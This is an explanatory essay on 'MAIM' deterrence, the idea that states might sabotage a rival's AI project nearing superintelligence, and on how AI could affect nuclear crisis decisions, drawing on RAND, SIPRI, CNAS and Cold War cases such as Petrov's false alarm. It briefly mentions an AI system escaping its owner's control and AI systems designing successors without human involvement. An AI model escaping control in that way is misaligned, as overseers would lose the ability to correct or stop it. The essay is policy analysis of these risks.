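The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two kinds of deterrence work quite differently. MAD was the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

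| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems close to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the project |
| How sure the damage is | Almost certain | Unknown |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, indefinitely | A delay of some years, until states agree on something more stable |

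Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD effective and find four of them missing in MAIM: a clear red line, a clear view of the approaching danger, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are doubtful. A state might not be able to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack, its retaliation might fail, and an AI system could escape its owner's control in a way that a missile cannot.

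Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A rival that sees the project as a threat disables it, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody has a reason to be careful.

Sabotaging an AI project to stop a future capability is prevention, though it has been called "preemption". The saboteur has to act first, on a forecast, against a country that has attacked nobody, which is harder to justify than retaliating after a nuclear strike.

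### The premises

A MAIM threat works only if the state making it meets five conditions:

1. It can see a dangerous project in time.
2. It can disable the project.
3. It would accept the risk of trying.
4. It can make clear to its rival where the threshold lies.
5. It would hold back as long as the rival respected that threshold.

All five assume that being first to superintelligence brings dominance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this. They think progress may be gradual, rivals could steal the model, and nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into a decisive one, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about it.

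### Can a rival see a dangerous project in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe a rival's AI progress well enough for the threat of sabotage to deter it. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but a new algorithm can matter just as much and leaves nothing to photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

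The United States has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites. A breakthrough at one of them might come too fast for a foreign intelligence service to notice and report. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a real breakthrough. If each government also fears that the other is about to act on such a mistake, each has a reason to act first.

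False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is dangerous, and that an intelligence service recognises 90% of the dangerous projects but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 dangerous and 95 harmless ones. Even a service this accurate would be right in only about a third of its alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would help. They add that states will agree to inspections only under pressure, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

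It is unclear whether the threat of sabotage would make states more open. A government that wanted to avoid sabotage could invite inspectors, or it could hide the project better. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a project looks the same to the victim as spying to copy it. If an American company found a Russian intruder in its network, neither the company nor the White House could tell which kind of spying it was.

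### Can a rival disable it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can sabotage a rival's frontier AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is very lax. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a powerful state could block supplies for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all these threats would fall behind its competitors.

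Wildeford and Delaney answer that sabotage may only interrupt a project. Developers can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere, and may learn to spread a training run over many sites. The attacks of 2026 support both sides. Drones shut down large data centres in the Gulf and in Russia, but Yandex restored its key cloud services long before it could repair its buildings. Those attacks also interrupted commercial services, which is easier than stopping a state-backed project whose owner expects sabotage.

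Delaying the leader helps a close rival more than a distant one. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month interruption could have let China catch up. The same delay would help Russia much less, because it lacks the chips to use the time. Russia would have to keep repeating the sabotage, or hope that China caught up instead.

Supporters of MAIM also want data centres to remain vulnerable. One of them wrote in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power concentrated. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making AI systems harder to disrupt, and their strategy does not try to limit the pace of progress. A country cannot fully follow both recommendations. Leaving data centres exposed also makes them easier targets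 for terrorists, or for an enemy in a war unrelated to superintelligence.

### Would a rival accept the risk?

Sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be worse. China's leaders might reasonably choose to risk American domination of the world rather than nuclear war.

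Most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a similar objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They expect international norms to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. That may happen, but under present law, fear of a rival's future technology does not justify force, and a state that attacked before the norms changed would look like the aggressor to almost everyone.

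David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that governments would have the foresight to act at all. Wildeford and Delaney agree. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but a president or general secretary would still have to approve an attack.

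A simple test shows when sabotage would be worth the risk. Let s be the chance that the sabotage succeeds and B the loss it would avert. Let r be the chance that it causes a major escalation and L the loss if that happens. Sabotage pays only if

s × B > r × L

Suppose that s is 0.3, B is 100 and L is 1,000, so that a major war would be ten times as bad as losing the AI race. The left side is then 30, and the right side is below 30 only if r is less than 3%. A leader would therefore have to be more than 97% confident that the attack would not cause a major escalation.

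The test also shows which threats are believable. The chances of success and escalation in the table are invented, and B and L are the same as before.

| Act | Chance of success | Sabotage pays if the chance of escalation is below | Assumed chance of escalation | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering | 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 0.3 | 3% | 4% | No |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 6% | 20% | No |

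On these numbers, only the act least likely to work is worth trying. Different numbers would change which acts are worth trying, but a more damaging attack will usually be more likely to provoke a war, so the threat to bomb a data centre is the hardest to believe.

False alarms weaken all the threats. If only about a third of an intelligence service's alarms are right, the expected benefit of acting on one falls by about two-thirds, and the limit for an attack with a 30% chance of success drops from 3% to just under 1%. Treating a delay as if it permanently averted the loss also overstates the value of sabotage.

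Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence is already dangerous, so r should include only the risk that sabotage adds. Counting risk this way makes sabotage more attractive. If the chance of war is 5% without sabotage and 7% with it, r is 2%, and an attack with a 30% chance of success passes the test.

A leader's view of B matters even more. If he thought that losing the race would be as bad as a nuclear war, B would equal L. Sabotage would then be worthwhile whenever it was more likely to succeed than to cause a major escalation, and all three acts in the table would meet this condition. A claim that superintelligence means total domination can therefore make an attack more likely, even if the claim is false.

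### Can states agree on a threshold?

AI progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch, so the United States could keep making its models a little better without ever giving China an obvious moment to object. Wildeford and Delaney consider this one of MAIM's main weaknesses.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as the threshold, and they propose the intelligence recursion instead. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if thousands of AI systems were designing the next generation by themselves.

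Abecassis objects that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that it would take months to years, and that states could choose an earlier threshold for acting if it proved faster. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are guesses.

A recursion would also be hard to recognise from outside. Companies already use AI to help with research, and the human share of the work could shrink for years before it reached zero. A data centre training a model under human direction looks the same from a satellite as one where no human is involved. Moscow or Beijing would need inspectors or very good spies to tell the difference.

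Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threshold for sabotage has to be exact. Judges apply laws that require "reasonable" behaviour, even though those laws don't define it precisely. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. States could begin with a vague warning and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would signal that the other side had gone too far.

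America's vague nuclear threats pose a problem for MAIM's supporters. If these threats stop other countries from attacking American infrastructure, they should also discourage attacks on American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the policy for this reason.

Sabotage is also a risky way to send a message. The victim has to discover it, work out who did it, and understand it as a limited warning. If the attacker hides the sabotage well enough to avoid retaliation, the victim may learn nothing from it.

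### Would either side hold back?

To deter a developer, a threat of sabotage must come with a promise not to attack if the developer stops. Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the developer would accept this bargain even if it believed the threat, because stopping would end its project for certain, whereas the sabotage might fail. Abecassis likewise argues that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

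Their objection can be illustrated with numbers. Let V be the value of the finished project to the developer, and suppose that sabotage would stop it with a probability of 30%. Continuing is then worth 0.7V on average, minus 30% of any further damage the sabotage does. Stopping is worth nothing, so the developer will stop only if the further damage is more than 2.3 times V. If superintelligence brings world dominance, as the MAIM paper argues, V is enormous, and the damage from wrecked data centres would fall far below that threshold.

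Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because they would forbid only the most dangerous methods. Suppose the developer could give up recursion and still get 80% of V from a slower programme. Continuing with a 30% chance of sabotage would have an expected value of 0.7V, less than the 0.8V from the slower programme, so the threat would be enough to deter it. At that chance of sabotage, the threat works whenever the permitted programme keeps more than 70% of the value. They add that even a developer who carried on would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

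Slowing an AI programme to avoid sabotage fails if it leaves the developer exposed. An American president might accept limits if China accepted the same ones and Washington could verify them, but not if he expected China to race ahead or make new demands. This is another commitment problem that threatening sabotage does not solve.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects the data centres and keeps rivals uncertain about its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear thresholds. Domestic politics could push Washington towards it, because opponents would portray any deal made under threat as giving in to blackmail.

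### An American plan and the Chinese reaction

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, examined the same kind of threat from the American side in *Superpowers and AGI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute with close links to government, published the study.

Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not think AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth or military power, and might fail to do so. He also finds that AGI is not yet the central goal of China's AI community.

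In his executive summary, Stokes recommends rehearsing when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants a diplomatic channel for the two governments to discuss AGI. The summary's recommendations do not include an attack.

According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His "final option" is kinetic attack, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

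These passages rank the options by danger and put bombing last, but headlines misreported this as a call to bomb China. TechRadar also attributed to Stokes the view that AGI is inevitable, although his study makes no such judgement. But he proposed that American agencies start working out what intelligence would justify such measures, which a foreign government could reasonably call planning.

The Chinese press reacted angrily. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, wrote on 4 September that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that CNAS has long advised the US government, and it warned that the idea could become official policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The news site Guancha reported the same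 day that critics called the proposal extremely reckless because it used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure.

Newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. *Global Times* often writes in this tone, and it had an interest in making Washington look dangerous. Still, its reaction suggests how a MAIM threat might sound to the threatened country. Stokes ranked the options carefully and recommended talks, but *Global Times* presented the study as evidence that the United States wants to keep China down by force.

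Supporters of MAIM could cite the CNAS study as evidence that they described the dynamic correctly, since a strategist considering a Chinese lead also arrived at sabotage. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, had already warned about such ideas in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, calling talk of bombing data centres "irresponsible rhetoric" that was "taking hold in capitals around the world". But think tanks examine many options that governments never adopt, and the CNAS study does not show that Washington has a plan for sabotage.

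### Why the threat is hardly mutual for Russia

MAIM assumes that each side has an AI project the other could wreck, as China and the United States do. Russia has no realistic route to superintelligence, so it could threaten American projects while having very little of its own to lose.

An American threat to sabotage Russian AI would therefore carry little weight in Moscow. Ukraine came close to testing this in October 2026, when its drone strikes put most of Russia's known AI supercomputers out of use for weeks. Russia went on attacking Ukrainian data centres, and the losses did not change its behaviour in any obvious way. However, the two countries were already at war, so the episode is a poor guide to peacetime.

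If Russia damaged an American data centre, the United States would have trouble finding a proportionate response. It could answer Chinese sabotage by disabling a Chinese data centre of similar value, but Russia has no comparable data centre. The United States would have to choose a different kind of target, such as a power station, a bank or a military network. Striking any of these is more likely to look like a new and larger attack, which raises r.

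Russia's own threat is weak for other reasons. American data centres are far away and numerous, and developers can copy their models. If Russia had a 10% chance of stopping an American project and B and L were 100 and 1,000, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the chance of major escalation was below 1%. A missile strike would exceed that limit, but a hidden cyberattack might not. No statement by Putin, Medvedev or the Foreign Ministry in late 2026 named a level of American AI that Russia would not tolerate, so Washington would not know where to stop.

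If Russian leaders come to believe that American AI will destroy their nuclear deterrent, B equals L, and the same 10% chance of success would justify an escalation risk of up to 10%. Russia's weakness in AI would then not restrain the Kremlin, and might make it more desperate.

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They also say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

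If they are right, better security at American laboratories could create a danger by closing off Russia's milder options. The danger is probably small, because a nuclear war would harm Russia far more than an American lead in AI that left its deterrent intact, and a stolen model would not help it much without chips. But Russia does not necessarily become safer to ignore as its chances of interfering shrink.

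Russia also has less to offer in a bargain. China could slow its AI development in exchange for American restraint, and each government could inspect the other. Russia is not in the race, so it cannot offer to slow down in return. It could let China make the threats and benefit from any American slowdown, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing might equally leave both far ahead, with no reason to consult Moscow.

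## How a crisis shortens decisions

A government has only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear alarm, compared with the months it can spend deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI. AI could shorten or lengthen the time available to respond to an alarm, depending on where governments use it.

### Crisis stability and inadvertent escalation

A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. Even if the two governments are furious with each other, each prefers to wait because a first strike would not save it from retaliation. Stability is a matter of degree, and in RAND work on the subject it means the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack during some period, such as the next hundred years. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, the two sides would have a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century.

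Inadvertent escalation happens when a government takes an action that its rival unexpectedly sees as crossing a threshold. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) distinguishes this from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Suppose American hackers disabled a Russian satellite to cut off ground troops from their commanders, and the satellite also carried messages for the nuclear forces. Washington would have intended a limited conventional attack, but Moscow might see it as preparation for a nuclear one.

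### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how two sides that both want peace could still decide to go to war. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

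Suppose that a government loses nothing if peace holds, 80 if it strikes first, because the enemy can still retaliate, and 100 if the enemy strikes first. If the government waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first is therefore better only if the government puts that probability above 80%.

Now suppose that AI helps one side find enemy missile launchers, and its expected losses from striking first fall to 40. Its threshold for attacking then falls to 40% as well. A level of fear that used to be harmless is now a reason to attack, even though neither side has become more aggressive. The enemy can make the same calculation, and it now has more reason to be afraid.

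Schelling asked whether fears of attack could compound through a "multiplier" effect, even between rational players. Suppose each side starts by putting the chance of attack at 25%, then adds half of whatever fear it attributes to the other. Its estimate rises to 37.5%, then to about 44%, and levels off at 50%. If the threshold for striking first is 80%, the estimate never reaches it, but if the threshold is 40%, both sides have a reason to strike after the second round. The fraction of one half is invented, and a smaller one would make the estimate level off lower.

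The 80% threshold also applies only if a government expects peace when nobody attacks. Suppose Russian leaders thought that waiting would leave them at the mercy of an American superintelligence, a loss they put at 30. The expected loss from waiting would then be 100p + 30(1 − p). If the loss from striking first were 80, the threshold would fall from 80% to about 71%. If it were 40, the threshold would fall from 40% to about 14%. A long-term fear of losing the AI race is therefore most dangerous when leaders also expect to lose little by striking first.

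Neither Russia nor the United States could strike first cheaply today, but exaggerated claims about AI might persuade a leader otherwise.

### Where the minutes go

A government that may be under attack must detect the launch, check that the warning is real, advise the leader, get a decision and send out the order. Some of the best publicly available data on how long this takes are for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. They were collected in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews US intelligence work for the White House. A US appeals panel declassified most of the review in 2015.

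| American weapon | Soviet warning time before the improvements | Soviet warning time in late 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | About 13 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 5 to 15 minutes | A little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II missiles in West Germany | Not yet deployed | About 8 minutes, by Soviet calculations |

The improvements were new radars and satellites that could detect a launch. The eight-minute figure was a mistake. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres.

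In most circumstances, Soviet leaders would have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders, possibly while moving to a bunker. In exercises, some crews launched their missiles within three minutes of receiving the order. If leaders had 15 minutes' warning of a submarine attack and used ten to decide and three to launch, they had about two minutes to check whether the warning was real. With only eight minutes' warning, they had five minutes to check it, get advice and decide.

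Some missiles are now harder to see coming, though they are not much faster than older ones. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Russia's hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons leave less time for a human decision than at any point since the Cold War. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ordinary warheads, so ground radars detect them later, and an attack on satellites could delay the first warning.

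Haste also makes a decision less predictable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), Schelling wrote that a quick decision may depend on who is in the room, whether a particular study is finished and how forcefully one adviser speaks. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where a leader can slip despite his best efforts, rather than a cliff edge where he can stand safely.

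Leaders sometimes create a risk of disaster on purpose, to frighten an opponent with a danger that neither side fully controls. Schelling imagined exposing both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for every week that the opponent refuses to give way. After 13 weeks, the total risk would be about 12%. Leaders using this tactic need some idea of how large the risk is, which would be harder to judge if both armed forces relied on software that had never been used in a crisis.

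### Launch on warning

A country with a launch-on-warning posture keeps missiles ready to fire within minutes, so its leaders can launch them after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States both have this posture.

Fear of losing missiles on the ground shortens the time leaders have to decide. In the early 1980s, about 95% of the warheads on Soviet silo missiles were ready to launch within several minutes, according to the Advisory Board. Soviet bombers would have needed hours or days to get ready, and only 15–18% of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there. The silo missiles therefore had to make up for the low readiness of the bombers and submarines, even though the silos could not be moved.

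The alternative to launching on warning is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. France has no launch-on-warning posture, and China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This gives their leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false.

A leader takes an alarm more seriously if he already expects an attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a crisis leads him to put the chance of attack at one in 100, he would calculate a 91% chance that the same alarm is real. That is above the 80% threshold in the earlier example, although the sensors have detected nothing different. If panic made him overestimate the chance of attack, he could start a nuclear war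 over a false alarm.

### What AI could change at each step

Participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) broadly agreed that armed forces already use AI in parts of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, mainly early warning and signals processing.

AI could recognise a launch in sensor data sooner than a person would. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that developers would have to train it on simulations, since there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. It could fail on an event the simulations left out. An enemy or a third party might also hack it or feed it false signals. Horowitz adds that a government that fully trusted such a system might cut the number of officers watching the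 screens.

Analysts then have to judge whether the warning makes sense. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what a rival leader intends. AI is good at puzzles because physical laws determine the answer. It is much less reliable about intentions, which leaders most need to know in a crisis but no sensor can measure directly.

AI can also shape the advice that reaches a leader. Decision-support systems may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Even a system that only describes the situation can push a leader towards using force, depending on what it displays first and how confident its wording is. Some researchers have tested language models as advisers in simulated crises, but much simpler software has the same problem.

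People tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites laboratory work by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Patriot missile crews made a similar mistake in 2003, when they trusted their system's identification of targets too much and fired on their own side. A nuclear warning officer would be better trained than the laboratory participants, but would have far less time than most of them and far more to fear from a missed attack.

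On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control, and communications) profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout the system, particularly in early warning, but would have the president alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts and reported the concern that keeping a human in charge may be necessary but not sufficient, because new technology can make the information that person relies on less reliable. McGuire's rule does not solve this problem. Pledges to keep humans in control cover only the decision to launch, not the information behind it, so a president could keep full authority over the arsenal and still launch weapons in response to a false warning of an attack.

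### AI outside nuclear command

Much military AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons but could still affect a nuclear decision. In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes and three colleagues cover this entanglement alongside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the balance of nuclear forces. They argue that the danger of any particular use depends on the role of humans, whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence.

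By those standards, a program that highlights suspicious signals for an officer who also has a separate radar feed is fairly safe. It becomes much more dangerous if it also filters the radar feed, because one error could then produce two confirmations that appear independent.

Many weapons and sensors serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, as SIPRI notes. An AI system might correctly identify an Iskander launch and predict its target within seconds, but the flight path would not show commanders whether the warhead was nuclear.

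AI could also speed up conventional war. Horowitz describes a fear that a country might lose so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders with this fear might adopt launch on warning or let lower-ranking commanders fire nuclear weapons. Russia has more reason to worry than the United States because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's. But nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeats, and even a rapid defeat would not destroy Russia's ability to retaliate.

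Horowitz thinks a state's willingness to take risks with unproven AI depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A government that fears losing that capability may accept the risks to gain speed, which a confident government has little reason to do. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more vulnerable. Both points suggest that AI will put less pressure on Russia than on China or North Korea.

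Russia's politics may favor automating nuclear decisions. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and Horowitz suggests that some might use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. Russia has also shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. This is not direct evidence about Russian warning systems, and Horowitz stresses that there is too little experience anywhere to settle the question empirically.

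### How AI could buy time

The same AI software that rushes leaders into a decision could also give them more time to think by recognising a launch sooner. Horowitz expects that this could reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning with a hasty attack. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities that the interviewed experts identified.

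AI might also prevent false alarms. The hypothetical warning system above produces one roughly every three years. If AI made them ten times rarer, there would be one about every 27 years. However, an alarm in a crisis would then have a 99% chance of being real instead of 91%, and officers who had never seen the system fail would be less prepared to question it. This is still an improvement overall, provided the estimate of the system's reliability is correct.

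False alarms can be reduced only so far. Schelling observed that reducing the danger below a certain level may create other dangers that outweigh it. A system that raises the alarm only when it is almost certain may miss a real attack or report it too late. Better software would allow fewer errors of both kinds, but a government would still have to trade one kind against the other.

A rival can also eliminate the extra warning time that new technology provides. The Soviet Union spent years on radars and satellites that more than doubled its warning of an attack by land-based missiles. Soviet planners then concluded that the US Pershing II missile left them with less time than they had before that work began.

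Horowitz expects users to trust military AI too much at first. After some failures, he expects them to trust it too little, and they may then ignore a system that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should come to match the system's real performance. He also argues that armed forces have strong reasons to test AI thoroughly and keep control of it, because they want their weapons to work. This is persuasive for tasks that soldiers perform every day. Nuclear warning is different, because the kind of attack the system is meant to detect has never happened. Officers can learn from false alarms and exercises, but they cannot learn how well the system recognises a real attack.

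### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

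Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and he had doubts about it. An officer with more faith in the computers, or one trained on simulated attacks that began with a few missiles, might have reported the launch as real.

Oko was part of the programme that raised Soviet warning time from about 13 minutes to 30, but it also produced the false alarm. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted it.

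That may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything and several other people would have had to accept his report. Soviet leaders would normally have waited for confirmation from ground radars, which would have detected no missiles. But the radars could not have ruled out an attack until about 17 minutes into the expected 30-minute flight, and leaders who feared losing their silos might not have waited that long.

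### Operation RYaN

Petrov's superiors were already expecting trouble. Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs of an American surprise attack, according to CIA (1997). This monitoring programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad looked for clues such as lights burning late in government buildings.

In Moscow, the KGB also used a computer model, which the Advisory Board calls VRYAN. About 200 employees entered data on some 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. The model combined them into a single number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

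| Soviet score | KGB interpretation |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual result in 1984 |
| 40 | The threshold of dangerous inferiority |

The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, once a month. The Advisory Board suspected that Soviet leaders took the results seriously because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and the model looked scientific.

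The KGB's VRYAN computer model is one of the closest historical precedents for AI advice on nuclear war, although it had nothing like modern machine learning. The KGB assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so it treated a fall in the model's score for relative Soviet strength as a warning of attack. But a poor harvest or slow progress in electronics could lower the score without any change in American intentions. The model therefore presented a slow decline, which might motivate a preventive war, as evidence of an imminent strike, which would call for a pre-emptive one. Because this error came from the KGB's initial assumption, a faster computer with more data would have produced the same error sooner.

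It is unclear how much the model influenced policy. A partly censored passage in the Advisory Board's review suggests the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks if the score had fallen below 40. But the board also says the model was apparently not connected to military plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had prepared any response based on it.

### Able Archer and the dispute over 1983

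From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, much of the Advisory Board's account is still secret, but the published parts indicate that at least some Soviet leaders feared the exercise was a cover for a real attack.

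The officers running the exercise saw evidence of the unusual Soviet alert and did nothing. The Advisory Board thought this reduced the danger, but that the officers had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them how worried Moscow was. If they had raised their own alert in response, each side would have had new evidence for its fears. A decision-support system trained to match an opponent's readiness might have recommended raising the alert.

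People still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. In May and August 1984, American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. The Advisory Board rejected this in 1990, judging that the fear had been genuine and that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". The CIA's 1997 study also found that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. President Reagan had asked in March 1984 whether the Soviets were really afraid or just making propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the right answer was "both".

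The historian Simon Miles, however, concluded in a 2020 article titled "The War Scare That Wasn't" that Able Archer did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war. He drew on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries.

The disagreement is partly about whether Soviet leaders were frightened in general and partly about whether they nearly attacked that week. There is good evidence of general fear, including secret orders to intelligence officers, shorter readiness times for missile submarines, and testimony from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who defected to Britain. The evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order a nuclear strike in November is much weaker. Some air forces were on heightened alert, but that is a much smaller step than ordering a launch, and the Advisory Board relied partly on sources that outsiders still cannot examine.

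Even if Miles is right about Able Archer, the fear of an attack still mattered. Petrov's false alarm came six weeks before the exercise. If it had come during the five-day exercise, when some Soviet leaders already suspected an attack, they would have needed less evidence to believe it.

The Advisory Board's main criticism was that American analysts chose the explanation they thought most likely and dismissed the rest. The board wanted them to also consider how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting each one. Suppose ignoring a genuine Soviet fear would do 100 units of harm, and reassuring Moscow unnecessarily would do 5. Reassurance would then be worthwhile if there were more than a 5% chance that the fear was genuine. An AI system would repeat the analysts' 1984 mistake if it gave a president only the most likely explanation.

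### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than a hundred small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. The operation, called Spider's Web, hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those were destroyed. SIPRI cites the operation as one of several cases in which Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against sites linked to Russia's nuclear forces.

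Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine mentions drones among the air and space attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. It also covers attacks on important sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. A strict reading might have included the bomber bases that Ukraine attacked with drones in June 2025, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

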